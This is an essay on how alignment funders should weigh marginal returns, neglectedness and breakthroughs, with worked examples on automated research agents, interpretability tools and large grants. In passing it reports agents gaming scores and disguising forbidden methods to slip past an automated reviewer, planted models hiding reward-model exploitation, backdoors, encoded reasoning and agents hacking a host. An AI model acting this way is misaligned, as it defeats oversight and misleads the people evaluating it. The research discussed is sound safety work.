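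Potts (2025) defended the field in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a few months before the announcement. He answered the charge that interpretability never improves anything with examples going back to 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising a network to build a record-setting image classifier. He also pointed out that researchers had once dismissed neural networks as a dead end. That is a good reason not to write off a field, but it only weakly supports funding this one, because many dismissed ideas were dead ends.

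Potts found the criticism about safety hardest to answer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. Nobody is publicly known to have used interpretability to find or fix the problem. Potts admitted that he had no safety success to point to. He said that if his own livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams testing its behaviour, and would also invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, made public later that year, fits that description rather well.

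### A cheap tool from 2026

In July 2026 an Anthropic team reported a new way to read a model's unspoken thoughts. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words a model's current activity would make it more likely to say, either now or later in the text:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}, \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

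The derivative measures how a small change in activity at layer *ℓ* would alter activity at the last layer. Averaging it over 1,000 texts removes effects specific to one text. *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activity into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of words, many of which the model never outputs.

These words seem to take part in the model's reasoning. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited, describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's internal "Spanish" for "French". When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French, but when it only had to continue the text, it still wrote in Spanish.

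Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on models with planted flaws. One model had learned to exploit biases in the reward models used in RLHF and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared near the top of the lens's list for this model even on unrelated prompts, such as a multiplication problem, but never for a comparison model without the flaw. An older and simpler version of the technique found neither word. Planted flaws may be easier to detect than real ones, though, because the training can leave a model representing the flaw all the time.

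Nanda, who wrote one of the reviews, and two of his trainees tested the lens on an open model. Some experiments worked, including those on multilingual text and typing errors. Those on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes or because the model was weaker. The team used 25 short texts instead of 1,000. A coding agent could do much of the work from the paper alone. A rough version for a far larger model, with 397 billion parameters, took about an hour on eight GPUs.

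The trainees soon found that Chinese phrases for "what does it mean" appeared in the model's activity when a sentence was ambiguous, and that suppressing these phrases made the model more likely to miss a pun. Neither result was in the paper. Nanda took this quick discovery as a sign that the lens opens up a lot of further work. The finding is a good small example of a breakthrough making new results easy, but it is preliminary and has no obvious use in safety yet.

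Nanda expects the lens to be about as useful in practice as sparse autoencoders, and easier and cheaper to make. It is better at suggesting explanations for odd behaviour than at confirming them, and it misses concepts that don't correspond to a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated auditor did moderately better with the lens than with sparse autoencoders in some settings, but did much worse at catching reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored.

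Either side of the argument over ambitious research could claim this result. The idea came from a theory of human consciousness, which is highly curiosity-driven research. But the method is simple, and it gives a partial reading that is useful for auditing a model, rather than a complete account of how the model works. For a funder, the low cost matters more than which side is right. A small grant can now pay for experiments that once would have needed a large one, but companies can also run them cheaply, and Nanda already wants to use the lens on Gemini.

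### What computer chips suggest

The best-known evidence on whether research gets harder over decades comes from Bloom and colleagues' 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In chip research, effort has risen eighteenfold since the early 1970s while the number of transistors on a chip has kept doubling roughly every two years, so productivity has fallen by about 7 per cent a year. They also find declines in farming and medicine, and estimate that productivity across the American economy halves about every thirteen years.

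Chip researchers had plenty of breakthroughs over those decades, and every generation of chips helped them design the next. On this measure, new tools did not make up for the increasing difficulty. That supports premise 4 over the long run, but a funder usually has to decide within a year or two of a breakthrough, and returns can rise for short periods during a long decline. A fall of 7 per cent a year would also take only about 13 per cent off productivity in two years, which is small compared with the effect of the funding increases described earlier.

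The comparison has other limits. The figures don't show how much of the fall came from harder problems and how much from researchers getting in each other's way, which matters if a funder expects fewer researchers to work in the area later. The fall also depends on measuring progress in doublings rather than in transistors added. Chip companies kept hiring because another doubling was still worth the money. If a safety result becomes more valuable as AI gets more powerful, a funder might sensibly keep funding the work too.

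### When machines do the routine studies

Interpretability's new tools still need people to use them. Automated research could have a larger effect on the next grant, because it replaces some of the labour that grants pay for. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Arb Research counted at most 20 people working on that agenda, but if agents do some of the research, headcount may soon be a poor guide to how much work it receives.

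The broadest test so far came in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude work on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and invented facts. For each failure, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could see one another's results, and each had up to 48 hours to raise the model's scores on three to five public tests. The researchers rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

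A method's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap on each of the ten failures. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The comparison with people is less clear. Anthropic, which carried out the study, reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. But the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Across the study, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results. The agents' figure for each failure was the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

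The cost comparison is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processor, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one person could earn for a single idea. The agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, at a cost of about $130. Even if people had done several times better with a chance to revise, the agents would still have been cheap.

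This should lower the value of grants for routine studies. If a funder pays someone $50,000 for a study that a machine could do as well for $2,000, she has bought $2,000 worth of progress. This is true even if nobody else has funded the study yet, because somebody can get it for $2,000 at any time. The next grant would therefore do little even if the field's spending looked low.

But agents can only do this if someone has decided what to measure. Before the agents started, people had chosen the ten failures and carefully checked the tests. When the agents improved a model's score on only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference when 30 runs with such an idea were compared with 30 without. This suggests researchers added little by proposing methods for a problem that was already well defined. The comparison didn't test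 how much they would add by finding a new problem.

An invented example shows how the value of this work could rise. Suppose that a reliable result requires someone to choose the question and build the tests, run the experiments, and check the outcome:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question and building tests | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Running experiments | $100,000 | $4,000 |
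| Checking the outcome | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $54,000 |
| Results per $1 million | 6.7 | 18.5 |

If a grant halved the cost of choosing and checking, perhaps by paying for shared tests, it would save $25,000 per result both before and after automation. Before automation, this would have raised the number of results per million dollars by 20 per cent, from 6.7 to 8. After automation, it would raise the number by 86 per cent, from 18.5 to about 34.5, because $25,000 is now nearly half the cost of a result.

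Checking could also become more expensive, because there is so much more to check. Paying a person $150 an hour to spend an hour on each of 150 attempts would cost $22,500, more than twenty times what the agents cost. Chen and colleagues used other AI systems for most of the checking. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by luck, but in some it disguised a forbidden method to get it past the automated reviewer. None of the winning methods came from cheating. The agents often revealed their cheating in their written reasoning, but a more capable or more determined system might not.

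The agents also depended on earlier human research. On flattery, 98 per cent of their proposals used one published technique. Without the initial literature survey, they closed 21 per cent of the gap rather than 29, though this compares only one run with the survey and one without. A grant for an unusual idea may therefore be worth more than before, since agents can quickly try variations once somebody has published it.

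Another experiment came closer to a company's real work. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 per cent. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on it, so the similar scores don't show that the two versions were almost equally safe.

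Automation will probably help least with failures that nobody has a test for, because they are new, rare or visible only after days of work. Debate and other methods for supervising AI on tasks people can't judge have the same problem. These agendas should therefore rise in a funder's ranking as measurable work gets easier, provided she can find people able to do them. Grants for building tests may not keep their advantage for long, though. Chen and colleagues also propose a system that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. If it worked, building tests would become easy too.

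## When a crowded agenda is still the best place for the next grant

A crowded agenda can still be the best place for the next grant, because the amount of money it already receives doesn't show what another million would do there. Funders may judge by the current amount anyway, since it is far easier to find out. People who compare charitable causes have argued about this shortcut for years, and most of their objections apply to alignment.

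### Comparing an agenda with its rivals

When an agenda has diminishing returns, the next million spent on it will do less than the last million did, but it may still do more than a million spent on another agenda with a smaller budget.

Suppose three agendas differ in productivity, *a*, and funders, as in the earlier case, share the same values and information and follow the equal-margins rule. If an agenda already receives *R* million dollars a year, the next million is worth *a*/(10 + *R*) points.

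| Agenda | Productivity (*a*) | Yearly spending | Value of the next million |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1,000 | $90 million | 10 points |
| Y | 300 | $20 million | 10 points |
| Z | 80 | $0 | 8 points |

Returns diminish in all three agendas. X is the most crowded, but it still ties with Y as the best place for the next grant. Z is the worst, and nobody funds it because even its first million would do less than another million in X or Y.

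The effect is weaker with real funders. Suppose a funder believes two agendas are equally productive, but one receives five times as much money. On the logarithmic curve, the next million is worth a fifth as much in the larger agenda as in the smaller one. If agendas with five times the money usually turn out to be twice as productive as she had thought, the figure is two-fifths, which still favors the smaller agenda, but only half as strongly.

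One reply is that this objection gives other funders too much credit. Many analysts have usually studied a cheap stock and been disappointed, whereas an alignment agenda with three researchers may be one that hardly any funder has looked at. The objection also barely weakens the first four premises, because a funder who follows one agenda through a breakthrough is comparing it with its own earlier state. It weakens premise 5 more, since she can't conclude that a rival agenda is better just because its budget is small.

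### Work that pays only when it is finished

Some people think a very powerful system that was nearly aligned might still be catastrophic, just as a vaccine that almost works may protect nobody.

Suppose a method yields nothing until researchers have spent $200 million on it, and is then worth 1,000 points. They have spent $180 million so far. The agenda looks crowded, and its record looks terrible because it has yielded nothing yet. But the next $20 million will buy 1,000 points, or 50 points per million dollars. If the best alternative yields 11 points per million, the same money would buy only 220 points there.

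The case for the grant is that only $20 million remains to be paid, not that $180 million has already been spent. If the remaining cost were $100 million, the yield would drop to 10 points per million and the alternative would be slightly better. One critic of the neglectedness heuristic would credit every dollar in such a project equally, which gives 5 points per million here, because somebody has to pay for the hard parts too. That average is sensible for deciding whether to begin the project, but it is the wrong figure for a funder who arrives at the end.

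Crowding can still matter through premise 2. A method this close to completion should be easy to fund. If there is an 80 per cent chance that others would provide the last $20 million just as quickly, her grant adds only 200 points in expectation, slightly less than the alternative. This ignores whatever the others would do with the money she saves them.

She also needs to know where the threshold is, and in research she rarely will. Suppose the method might need any total between $180 million and $1.44 billion, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain the threshold. The next $20 million then has about a 5 per cent chance of reaching it, so it is worth about 51 points instead of 1,000. Judged from today, a million spent once the total has reached $360 million is worth half as much as the next million, so expected returns can diminish even when the payoff comes all at once.

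Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, accepts this last point but thinks that assuming diminishing returns may lead people to overlook the best opportunities. He is criticizing effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the most effective ways of doing good. Its members often advise donors to take the "low-hanging fruit" first, meaning the cheap gains that nobody has yet funded. A donor who follows this advice never needs to save up for a large project, or to find out what she and other donors could do by pooling their money.

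Broi illustrates the danger with a game for two donors, here called Alice and Bob. The numbers show the total good that they do together:

| | Bob backs the large project | Bob takes an easy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice backs the large project | 2 | 0.6 |
| Alice takes an easy gain | 0.6 | 1 |

If Alice expects Bob to take an easy gain, she should take one too, and they end up with 1 when they could have had 2. In Broi's version, the two fail because neither considers a project too big for either to do alone. He adds that easy gains can make the large project harder. For example, when a charity provides a service that the state should provide, the people best able to lobby the state may turn to the charity instead. In alignment, an easy fix might remove the visible symptoms of a problem and with them the pressure to solve it.

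Broi doesn't claim that such large projects exist, and he found it hard to name an uncontroversial one. His criticism also applies less to a funder with a billion dollars a year than to many small donors, since the large funder can pay for most projects alone. But it is still a fair warning, because a funder who ranks agendas by the value of the next million will miss cases where the next hundred million, spent together, would be worth more than a hundred times the value of that first million.

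### Agendas that are too neglected

A new field faces obstacles that an established one has already overcome. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius at first thought it an advantage that seemingly nobody worked on the welfare of baitfish, or of rodents fed to pet snakes. But he then noticed that there was no earlier work to build on, every employee of a new organisation would be a beginner, and potential supporters had never heard of the problem.

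Whether these costs matter depends on how much money will follow. Suppose a new alignment agenda costs $6 million to set up and then yields 20 points per million, while an established one yields 12 points per million from the start:

| Total eventually spent | New agenda | Established agenda |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 80 points | 120 points |
| $15 million | 180 points | 180 points |
| $30 million | 480 points | 360 points |

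A funder who can give $10 million and doesn't expect other funders to join her should choose the established agenda. A funder who can give $30 million should choose the new agenda, unless it takes so long to set up that the results come too late. An agenda that has just had a breakthrough is probably among the cheapest to join.

saulius considers this only a minor argument, because the first grants to a new cause also buy information about whether it is promising. Ten hours spent on an agenda that nobody has studied will probably teach a funder more than ten hours on one she knows well. But information can be worth more in a crowded agenda, where more money depends on the answer. Suppose $100 million a year goes to one method, and a $2 million study has a one-in-ten chance of showing that half of that money achieves nothing. If the other funders would act on the result, the study redirects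 $5 million a year in expectation. The early enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders suggests that such a study could have been useful in 2023. It would have been a grant to a crowded agenda, and probably an unpopular one.

### Why nobody is working on it

An agenda may have few researchers because most people who looked at it thought it would fail. In that case, its small budget is evidence against funding it, and a funder who treats it as an opportunity is likely to pay for a failure.

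Neglect is a better sign that an agenda deserves funding when its cause is unrelated to the agenda's prospects. For example, future people can't pay for research, and most institutions dislike projects that will probably fail, even if success would be very valuable. Both causes apply to alignment, but the second may not last. Governments and companies take a danger more seriously as it becomes more visible, which has already happened with climate change and AI. If an agenda is neglected only because the danger still seems remote, a small early grant may be enough to get it started, and others will pay for the rest.

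If universities or companies would eagerly reward progress in a field and still nobody has made any, its problems are probably just hard. The low headcount in alignment theory is less clear evidence of difficulty, since companies have little to gain from most of the work and researchers may wait months to learn whether an idea works. Those are reasons to avoid a job in theory even if theory is valuable, but they don't show that it is.

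A funder could learn more by asking the people who considered an agenda and turned it down. GiveWell names some of the charities it has examined and decided not to prioritise, so donors can tell whether a charity was rejected or never examined. Alignment funders could do the same for agendas, though some researchers would dislike seeing their agendas listed.

### Direct evidence about the grant

A funder should learn more from even a brief look at what a grant would pay for than from the agenda's total budget. If she is choosing between two proposals, she can read the plans, talk to the researchers and compare their earlier results. After that, the total budget is mostly useful for judging whether the work would happen without the grant.

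The budget can be especially misleading when other people spend it badly. One critic of the heuristic went through a list of 76 animal charities in Britain and found that only four appeared to focus on factory farming, which he thought was by far the most important near-term problem in the area. Animal welfare is not a neglected cause by British standards, but a grant for farm animals could still do a lot of good. Researchers also differ greatly in how much they achieve, so funding an excellent one in a crowded agenda may do more good than funding an average one in an empty agenda. Large problems take longer to exhaust because they contain more tasks of every difficulty.

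Defenders answer that neglectedness is mainly a way to decide what to look at first. This is reasonable, although 80,000 Hours gives it equal standing with scale and solvability in its scores. Funders also have some reason to keep track of the total resources going to an agenda after they have the direct evidence. The people who know most about an agenda usually work in it, and they are likely to be enthusiastic after a breakthrough. A funder who hears from ten excited teams may not notice that they all propose roughly the same project.

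Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has proposed a definition that leaves room for both kinds of evidence. Its researchers define tractability as the share of a problem that the next unit of resources would solve. Multiplying this by importance gives marginal value directly:

$$\text{value of next dollar} = \text{value of full solution} \times \text{fraction solved by next dollar}$$

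Neglectedness is then one of several things that affect the second factor, along with others such as political opposition, economic incentives and how much coordination a solution needs. For agenda A after its breakthrough, this gives the same 5 points per million as the three-ratio equation, but the funder can now get the figure by studying what the next million would buy, without adding up everyone else's spending.

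Founders Pledge's procedure for using the definition is less convincing. It first ranks problems by importance relative to current spending, then judges whether the other influences on tractability should change the ranking. An agenda with no funding gets an infinite score in the first step, however bad it is. One critic pointed out that if you defined helping a single poor person as its own cause, and nobody was helping that person, it would outrank all of global poverty. The proposal's author regarded this as an edge case, but it is tempting to define causes this narrowly in alignment, because almost any research project is unique if you describe it narrowly enough.

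In the second step, a funder has to judge two agendas as though they had equal budgets, even though she knows they don't. Another commenter suggested scoring only importance and tractability, with neglectedness as one input to tractability, and giving it less weight when returns don't seem to diminish. That seems better, but some people may still find it easier to estimate what doubling the money for AI safety would achieve than what another $1,000 would. The older ratios are more useful for them.

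### The case for seeking out neglected agendas

AE Studio, a software consultancy that puts its profits into research, looks for plausible alignment approaches that few others are trying, which is almost the opposite of backing established agendas. It suspects that researchers have explored only a small part of the possible approaches, and may have settled on ideas that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. Its first list of ten approaches included copying the brain mechanisms behind empathy, using brain implants to make alignment researchers more capable, and lobbying governments to pay for alignment research.

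The mathematical argument is simple. If *n* neglected approaches each have an independent chance *p* of being crucial, the chance that at least one is crucial is

$$P = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 100 approaches each have an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. With 1,000 approaches, it is over 99 per cent.

AE Studio calls the model highly simplified and assumes independence for simplicity, but the result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that unusual approaches are the right kind to try. If they are, each has a 10 per cent chance of being crucial; otherwise, none of them is. Each approach still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is crucial falls from 63 per cent to 10 per cent.

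This strategy also has diminishing returns. If the approaches are independent, the first adds 1 percentage point to the chance of finding at least one crucial idea, while the hundredth adds about 0.37 points, because one of the other 99 may already have found one. The calculation also leaves out costs. A hundred approaches at $2 million each would cost $200 million, and a funder would want to know what the same money could achieve in one crowded agenda.

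Still, AE Studio has a good answer to the objection that an agenda may be neglected for a reason. It suggested two possible reasons for the neglect of its work on empathy. Alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science, so they may know little cognitive science, and they may wrongly think that learning from the brain means assuming AI will resemble one. These are guesses, but critics can check them. AE Studio also said its list might contain bad ideas and asked experts to comment.

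Such a list can quickly go out of date. It also included provably safe architectures, which AE Studio thought were probably the least neglected of the ten. ARIA's £59 million is for much the same kind of work. An organisation that backs neglected agendas therefore has to leave some of them once they attract money, which is awkward if it has hired people to work on them.

### What Coefficient Giving does

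Coefficient Giving's largest recent grants often go to people who have already succeeded, and it encourages its strongest grantees to propose bigger budgets. This need not contradict the argument that a successful agenda can lose marginal priority, because Coefficient Giving also says its goal is progress on "the most important and neglected problems" and expects to keep turning down good proposals.

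A recruitment post from May 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes three kinds of work by the funder's AI teams: answering proposals, renewing past grants with a special focus on expanding the best performers, and creating new organisations by finding a gap and recruiting a founder to fill it. The teams were shifting towards creating organisations because nobody had sent good applications for many of the gaps, and they had closed an open call for proposals to make time for this work. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders, similarly describes "critical, basic problems that no one owns".

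In the comments on the recruitment post, a reader named five well-known organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. The funder replied that a good organisation may have a funding gap because it is looking for other donors, because it is waiting for a busy grantmaker, or because more money would do some good, but less than the funder's bar requires "on the current margin". With this last reason, the funder applies the argument about marginal priority to proven teams it admires.

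The shortage of grantmakers also gives a funder a reason, largely unrelated to the research, to expand a crowded agenda. Suppose that renewing a $20 million grant takes 50 hours and yields 5 points of value per million dollars, while creating a new organisation takes 250 hours, costs $5 million and yields 20 points per million. Both produce 100 points, but the new organisation produces four times as much value per dollar, while the renewal produces five times as much per hour of the grantmaker's time. If the money would otherwise sit in an account for a year, which often happens according to the recruitment post, the renewal is the better choice.

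#### Redwood Research

In 2026, Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, which had received about $9.4 million in total from the funder by June 2022. Coefficient Giving praised Redwood for pioneering more than one agenda, which suggests that it is partly paying for the next one. It also mentioned that Redwood's chief scientist had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody could have listed that investigation as an agenda a year earlier, but a capable team was available when it was needed.

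The public statement doesn't break down the $70 million, though, so most of it may be for work Redwood already does. Even then, it might not be a grant to a crowded agenda, since Arb Research estimated that 5 to 50 people were working on control. But if a researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, $35 million a year would pay for 70 people, more than the top of that range. The next funder of control should therefore include this grant when judging how crowded the agenda is.

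Past success is also weaker evidence about a team than it looks. Some pioneers were lucky, and a team that was right about one agenda has a reason to keep believing in it. A funder who wants to pay for new ideas could give the team flexible funding, then check at renewal whether it has dropped any lines of work.

#### Resolution

Resolution is a clearer case of backing someone's next agenda. Geoffrey Irving, who leads it, played an important early part in RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind. The new organisation will instead combine theory with experiments to look for principled reasons to expect an AI system to stay aligned in situations nobody can test. Resolution argues that no large alignment organisation focuses on theory, and that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few ideas, most of them purely experimental. A grant to Resolution would be a very good fit for a funder who accepted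 premise 5 after the success of RLHF.

Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes Alexander Berger as calling Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution the funder's biggest yet for technical AI safety. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. This sensibly protects against diminishing returns, because Coefficient Giving pays the last third only if Resolution can use it. Coefficient Giving is initially the only funder, so there is little doubt about who would otherwise have paid.

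The case for giving so much at once is that returns to theory may increase before they diminish. Resolution thinks that existing theoretical groups have not yet affected how companies train their largest models, and that small organisations can't easily afford the engineering needed to automate research. It also expects ideas from different areas to fill one another's gaps. If superintelligence is a few years away, separate organisations that exchange ideas only every six months will do so very few times. A single organisation can also spread the large cost of good security over many projects, and companies may demand that security before they share their best models.

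This is a practical example of Broi's large project, and as usual with such projects, nobody knows where the threshold is. Resolution admits that all its research bets could fail. It was also raising money for a big organisation, which gave it a reason to favour the theory that big organisations do better. But several of its founders had already worked together across two organisations and found that their approaches complemented each other, so its case rests on at least some experience.

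Resolution hopes to have between 40 and 80 staff within two years. Arb Research counted between 14 and 73 people across eight theoretical agendas, so one grant could make theory much less neglected. However, some of the new staff will come from groups that already did this work, and Resolution acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers for everyone else. Coefficient Giving has also approved an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that would bring leading mathematicians into AI safety, which might ease the shortage.

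Neither grant does much for people at the start of their careers. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and it has asked for ideas about how the field could create something like postdoctoral positions for young people with their own agendas. A funder who likes theory but arrives after the $160 million might do more good by paying for those positions than by adding to Resolution's budget.

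## How to decide whether to move money after a breakthrough

If an inflow has passed the break-even multiple and a rival agenda now has higher marginal value, as premise 5 requires, the funder still has to decide how much money to move. Moving a small amount may be enough to make the two agendas' marginal values equal.

### How much to move

In the logarithmic example, agenda A has a productivity of 3 after its breakthrough and receives $100 million a year, so its next million is worth 0.03 points. Suppose that agenda B has a productivity of 0.7 and receives $20 million. B's next million is worth 0.035 points, so B is the better place for the next grant. Equal margins require moving *m* million dollars from A to B, where

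$$m = \frac{a_B R_A - a_A R_B}{a_A + a_B}$$

and *a* and *R* are each agenda's productivity and spending. This comes to only $2.7 million. A then has $97.3 million and B has $22.7 million, and the next million is worth about 0.031 points in both.

If B were more productive, more money should move. The table assumes that the funder supplies $20 million of A's $100 million, and compares moving the best amount with moving all of it:

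| B's productivity | Value of B's next million | Best amount to move | Gain from moving that amount | Gain from moving all $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.035 points | $2.7 million | 0.007 points | −0.184 points |
| 1.0 | 0.050 points | $10.0 million | 0.089 points | 0.024 points |
| 1.4 | 0.070 points | $18.2 million | 0.303 points | 0.301 points |

When B's productivity is 0.7, the best move gains only about as much as a new gift of $200,000 would. Moving more than about $5.6 million does worse than moving nothing, and moving all the money out of A loses nearly thirty times as much as the best move gains. When B's productivity is 1.4, moving all of it is almost ideal. B ranks above A in every row, so the funder can't decide from the ranking alone whether to move a little money or all of it.

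The amount to move also depends on how fast returns fall. If the two agendas have the same marginal values today but returns follow the square-root curve, $5.7 million should move instead of $2.7 million. With Cook and Corlouer's central exponent of 0.3, the amount is $3.9 million. All three amounts are much smaller than a full exit would require.

Uncertainty about B affects the timing more than the amount. On the logarithmic curve, value is proportional to productivity, so the amount to move depends only on the average estimate. If B's productivity is equally likely to be 1.4 or zero, the average is 0.7 and the funder should still move $2.7 million this year. But if a year of work would show which figure is right, she could then move another $15.5 million or take her money back out. This is a good reason to move the money in steps, particularly when the early grants pay for the work that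 shows how productive B is.

### Moving money within the agenda

Before moving money from A to B, the funder should check whether part of A is still better than B. Suppose that $92 million of A's money goes to work that companies want, with a productivity of 2.7, and $8 million goes to the residual work, with a productivity of 0.3. The next million is worth 0.029 points in the work companies want and 0.038 points in the residual work, and the residual work's figure is higher than B's. To make the next million equally valuable in all three, the funder would take $4.4 million from the work companies want and give $1.7 million to the residual work and $2.7 million to B.

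This kind of move is also easier to make, because the researchers already know the field and have the software, and the grantmaker already knows the researchers. It works less well if the residual work needs different skills, as it might if the popular part is experimental and the residual work is mostly mathematical.

A funder can have good reasons to shift money within an agenda even when nobody else has joined it. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the British agency changed its programme on AI with mathematical safety guarantees in November 2025. It kept the programme's overall aim but dropped plans to invest in specialised AI systems that would use its tools, and planned to spend more on the tools themselves. ARIA made the change because frontier AI had advanced faster than it expected, not because of crowding.

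### How one funder chose among topics

Open Philanthropy (2025), which has since become Coefficient Giving, described 21 research areas in a call for technical safety proposals. It put a star on seven favourites and a dagger on three areas for which it would have a high bar. Applicants with a choice of topics, it advised, should avoid the dagger areas. These were its reasons:

| Dagger area | What it covers | Reasons for the high bar |
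|---|---|---|
| More transparent architectures | Designing models that are easier to interpret from the start | More intellectual appeal than tractability; possible lack of expertise to judge proposals |
| Conceptual clarity about risks from powerful AI | Careful arguments about which dangers to expect and which research would help | The same two reasons |
| New moonshots for aligning superintelligence | Entirely new agendas for systems far more capable than people | No clear progress so far, especially on methods that could compete with today's on computing cost; possible lack of expertise to judge proposals |

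Open Philanthropy set a high bar for moonshots even though it thought that people had put little effort into aligning superintelligence relative to its importance. A funder who chose agenda B by neglectedness alone might have picked the moonshots, and would then have run into the problems that led Open Philanthropy to set that bar.

The funder set a high bar for moonshots but was still open to them. It offered planning grants of three or six months so that applicants could develop a proposal before anyone paid for the full project. It also asked for a strong record of progress in a difficult field where feedback is limited. A year later it gave $160 million to Resolution, which was fairly close to a moonshot and had a leader with such a record. A well-known founder may make an unusual proposal easier to judge, though that is only a guess about why this one was funded.

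In some starred areas, progress counted in an agenda's favour. One such area is research on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Some researchers had built backdoors that survived safety training, others had found ways to detect or remove them, and Open Philanthropy wanted to fund more of both kinds of work. Each side's successes create new problems for the other to solve, so the easy results may take longer to run out.

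The funder paid more attention to what others were doing when it described the projects it wanted within an area. It called sparse autoencoders and related methods a significant breakthrough but noted that many researchers were already trying to improve them, so it preferred proposals that differed substantially from existing techniques over small changes that raised a score on a standard measure. Finding better representations of a model's concepts got no star. Using knowledge of a model's internals for practical tasks got one, provided that researchers compared their methods with the best ones that don't look inside the model.

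Open Philanthropy took the same approach in two other areas. In one, training small models to do more of their reasoning in readable text, it wanted work that went further than commercial researchers already had reason to go. The other was encoded reasoning, in which a model hides steps it needs in innocent-looking words. Open Philanthropy limited this area to encoded reasoning partly because most research on whether models report their reasoning faithfully had neglected it, and partly because the funder thought it was riskier than other kinds of unfaithfulness and easier to prevent.

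### Grantmakers' time

In 2026, Coefficient Giving said that staff time was the main thing keeping it from having more impact. When a funder has money but too little staff time to assess proposals, deciding to move money also uses some of that time.

Suppose a grantmaker works 1,800 hours a year and commits $30 million that would otherwise go unspent. At 0.03 points per million, she adds 0.9 points a year, or 0.0005 points an hour. Moving $2.7 million to B gains 0.0065 points in the first year, so it is worth at most 13 hours of her time. She could easily spend longer than that reading about B. The $18.2 million move would justify about 600 hours.

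Funders usually judge how neglected a problem is by the dollars already going to it. If grantmakers' time is scarcer than money, they should also count the hours anyone spends looking for good projects. One agenda might receive $100 million through five large renewals that took 250 hours to assess, while another receives $5 million through small grants that took 1,000 hours. If the value of scrutiny grows with the logarithm of hours, at the same rate for both agendas, the next hour adds four times as much value in the larger one.

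Few people can provide those hours. In March 2026, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker made a quick, low-confidence estimate that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate AI safety grants worldwide. If they handled all of the roughly $1.85 billion that thirteen funders expect to give this year, each would handle $31 million to $62 million. He had also found that spending about a week on a topic nobody had properly examined could turn up good opportunities, even at an organisation that had made grants for a decade.

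The dagger areas also suggest that more money won't help much if a funder can't tell good proposals in an area from bad ones. The funder might do better to hire someone who can judge the work, or to give money to another funder who already employs such a person.

Faster procedures make small moves of money more worthwhile. Coefficient Giving now usually needs active approval from only one person besides a grant's main investigator, and it approved Jacob Tsimerman's $10 million grant for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. But it saves the most time on grants clearly above its bar, and a choice between two agendas with nearly equal marginal values is rarely that clear.

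### How other funders respond

The two-agenda model assumes that everyone else's spending stays the same when the funder moves money out of A. If others instead replace half of what she withdraws, A loses only half a million for each million she moves. On the logarithmic curve, she should then move all $20 million to B, even with B's productivity at 0.7. This holds only if the replacement money would otherwise have done little good. If it comes from projects as valuable as A's, the replacement only shifts the loss to those projects, and the best amount to move is still about $2.7 million.

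Other funders might follow her out, perhaps because they take her exit as a judgment on the quality of the research. If the money they withdraw leaves alignment altogether, about $170,000 for every million she moves is enough to cancel the benefit. The right decision can therefore depend more on how they react than on the gap between 0.03 and 0.035.

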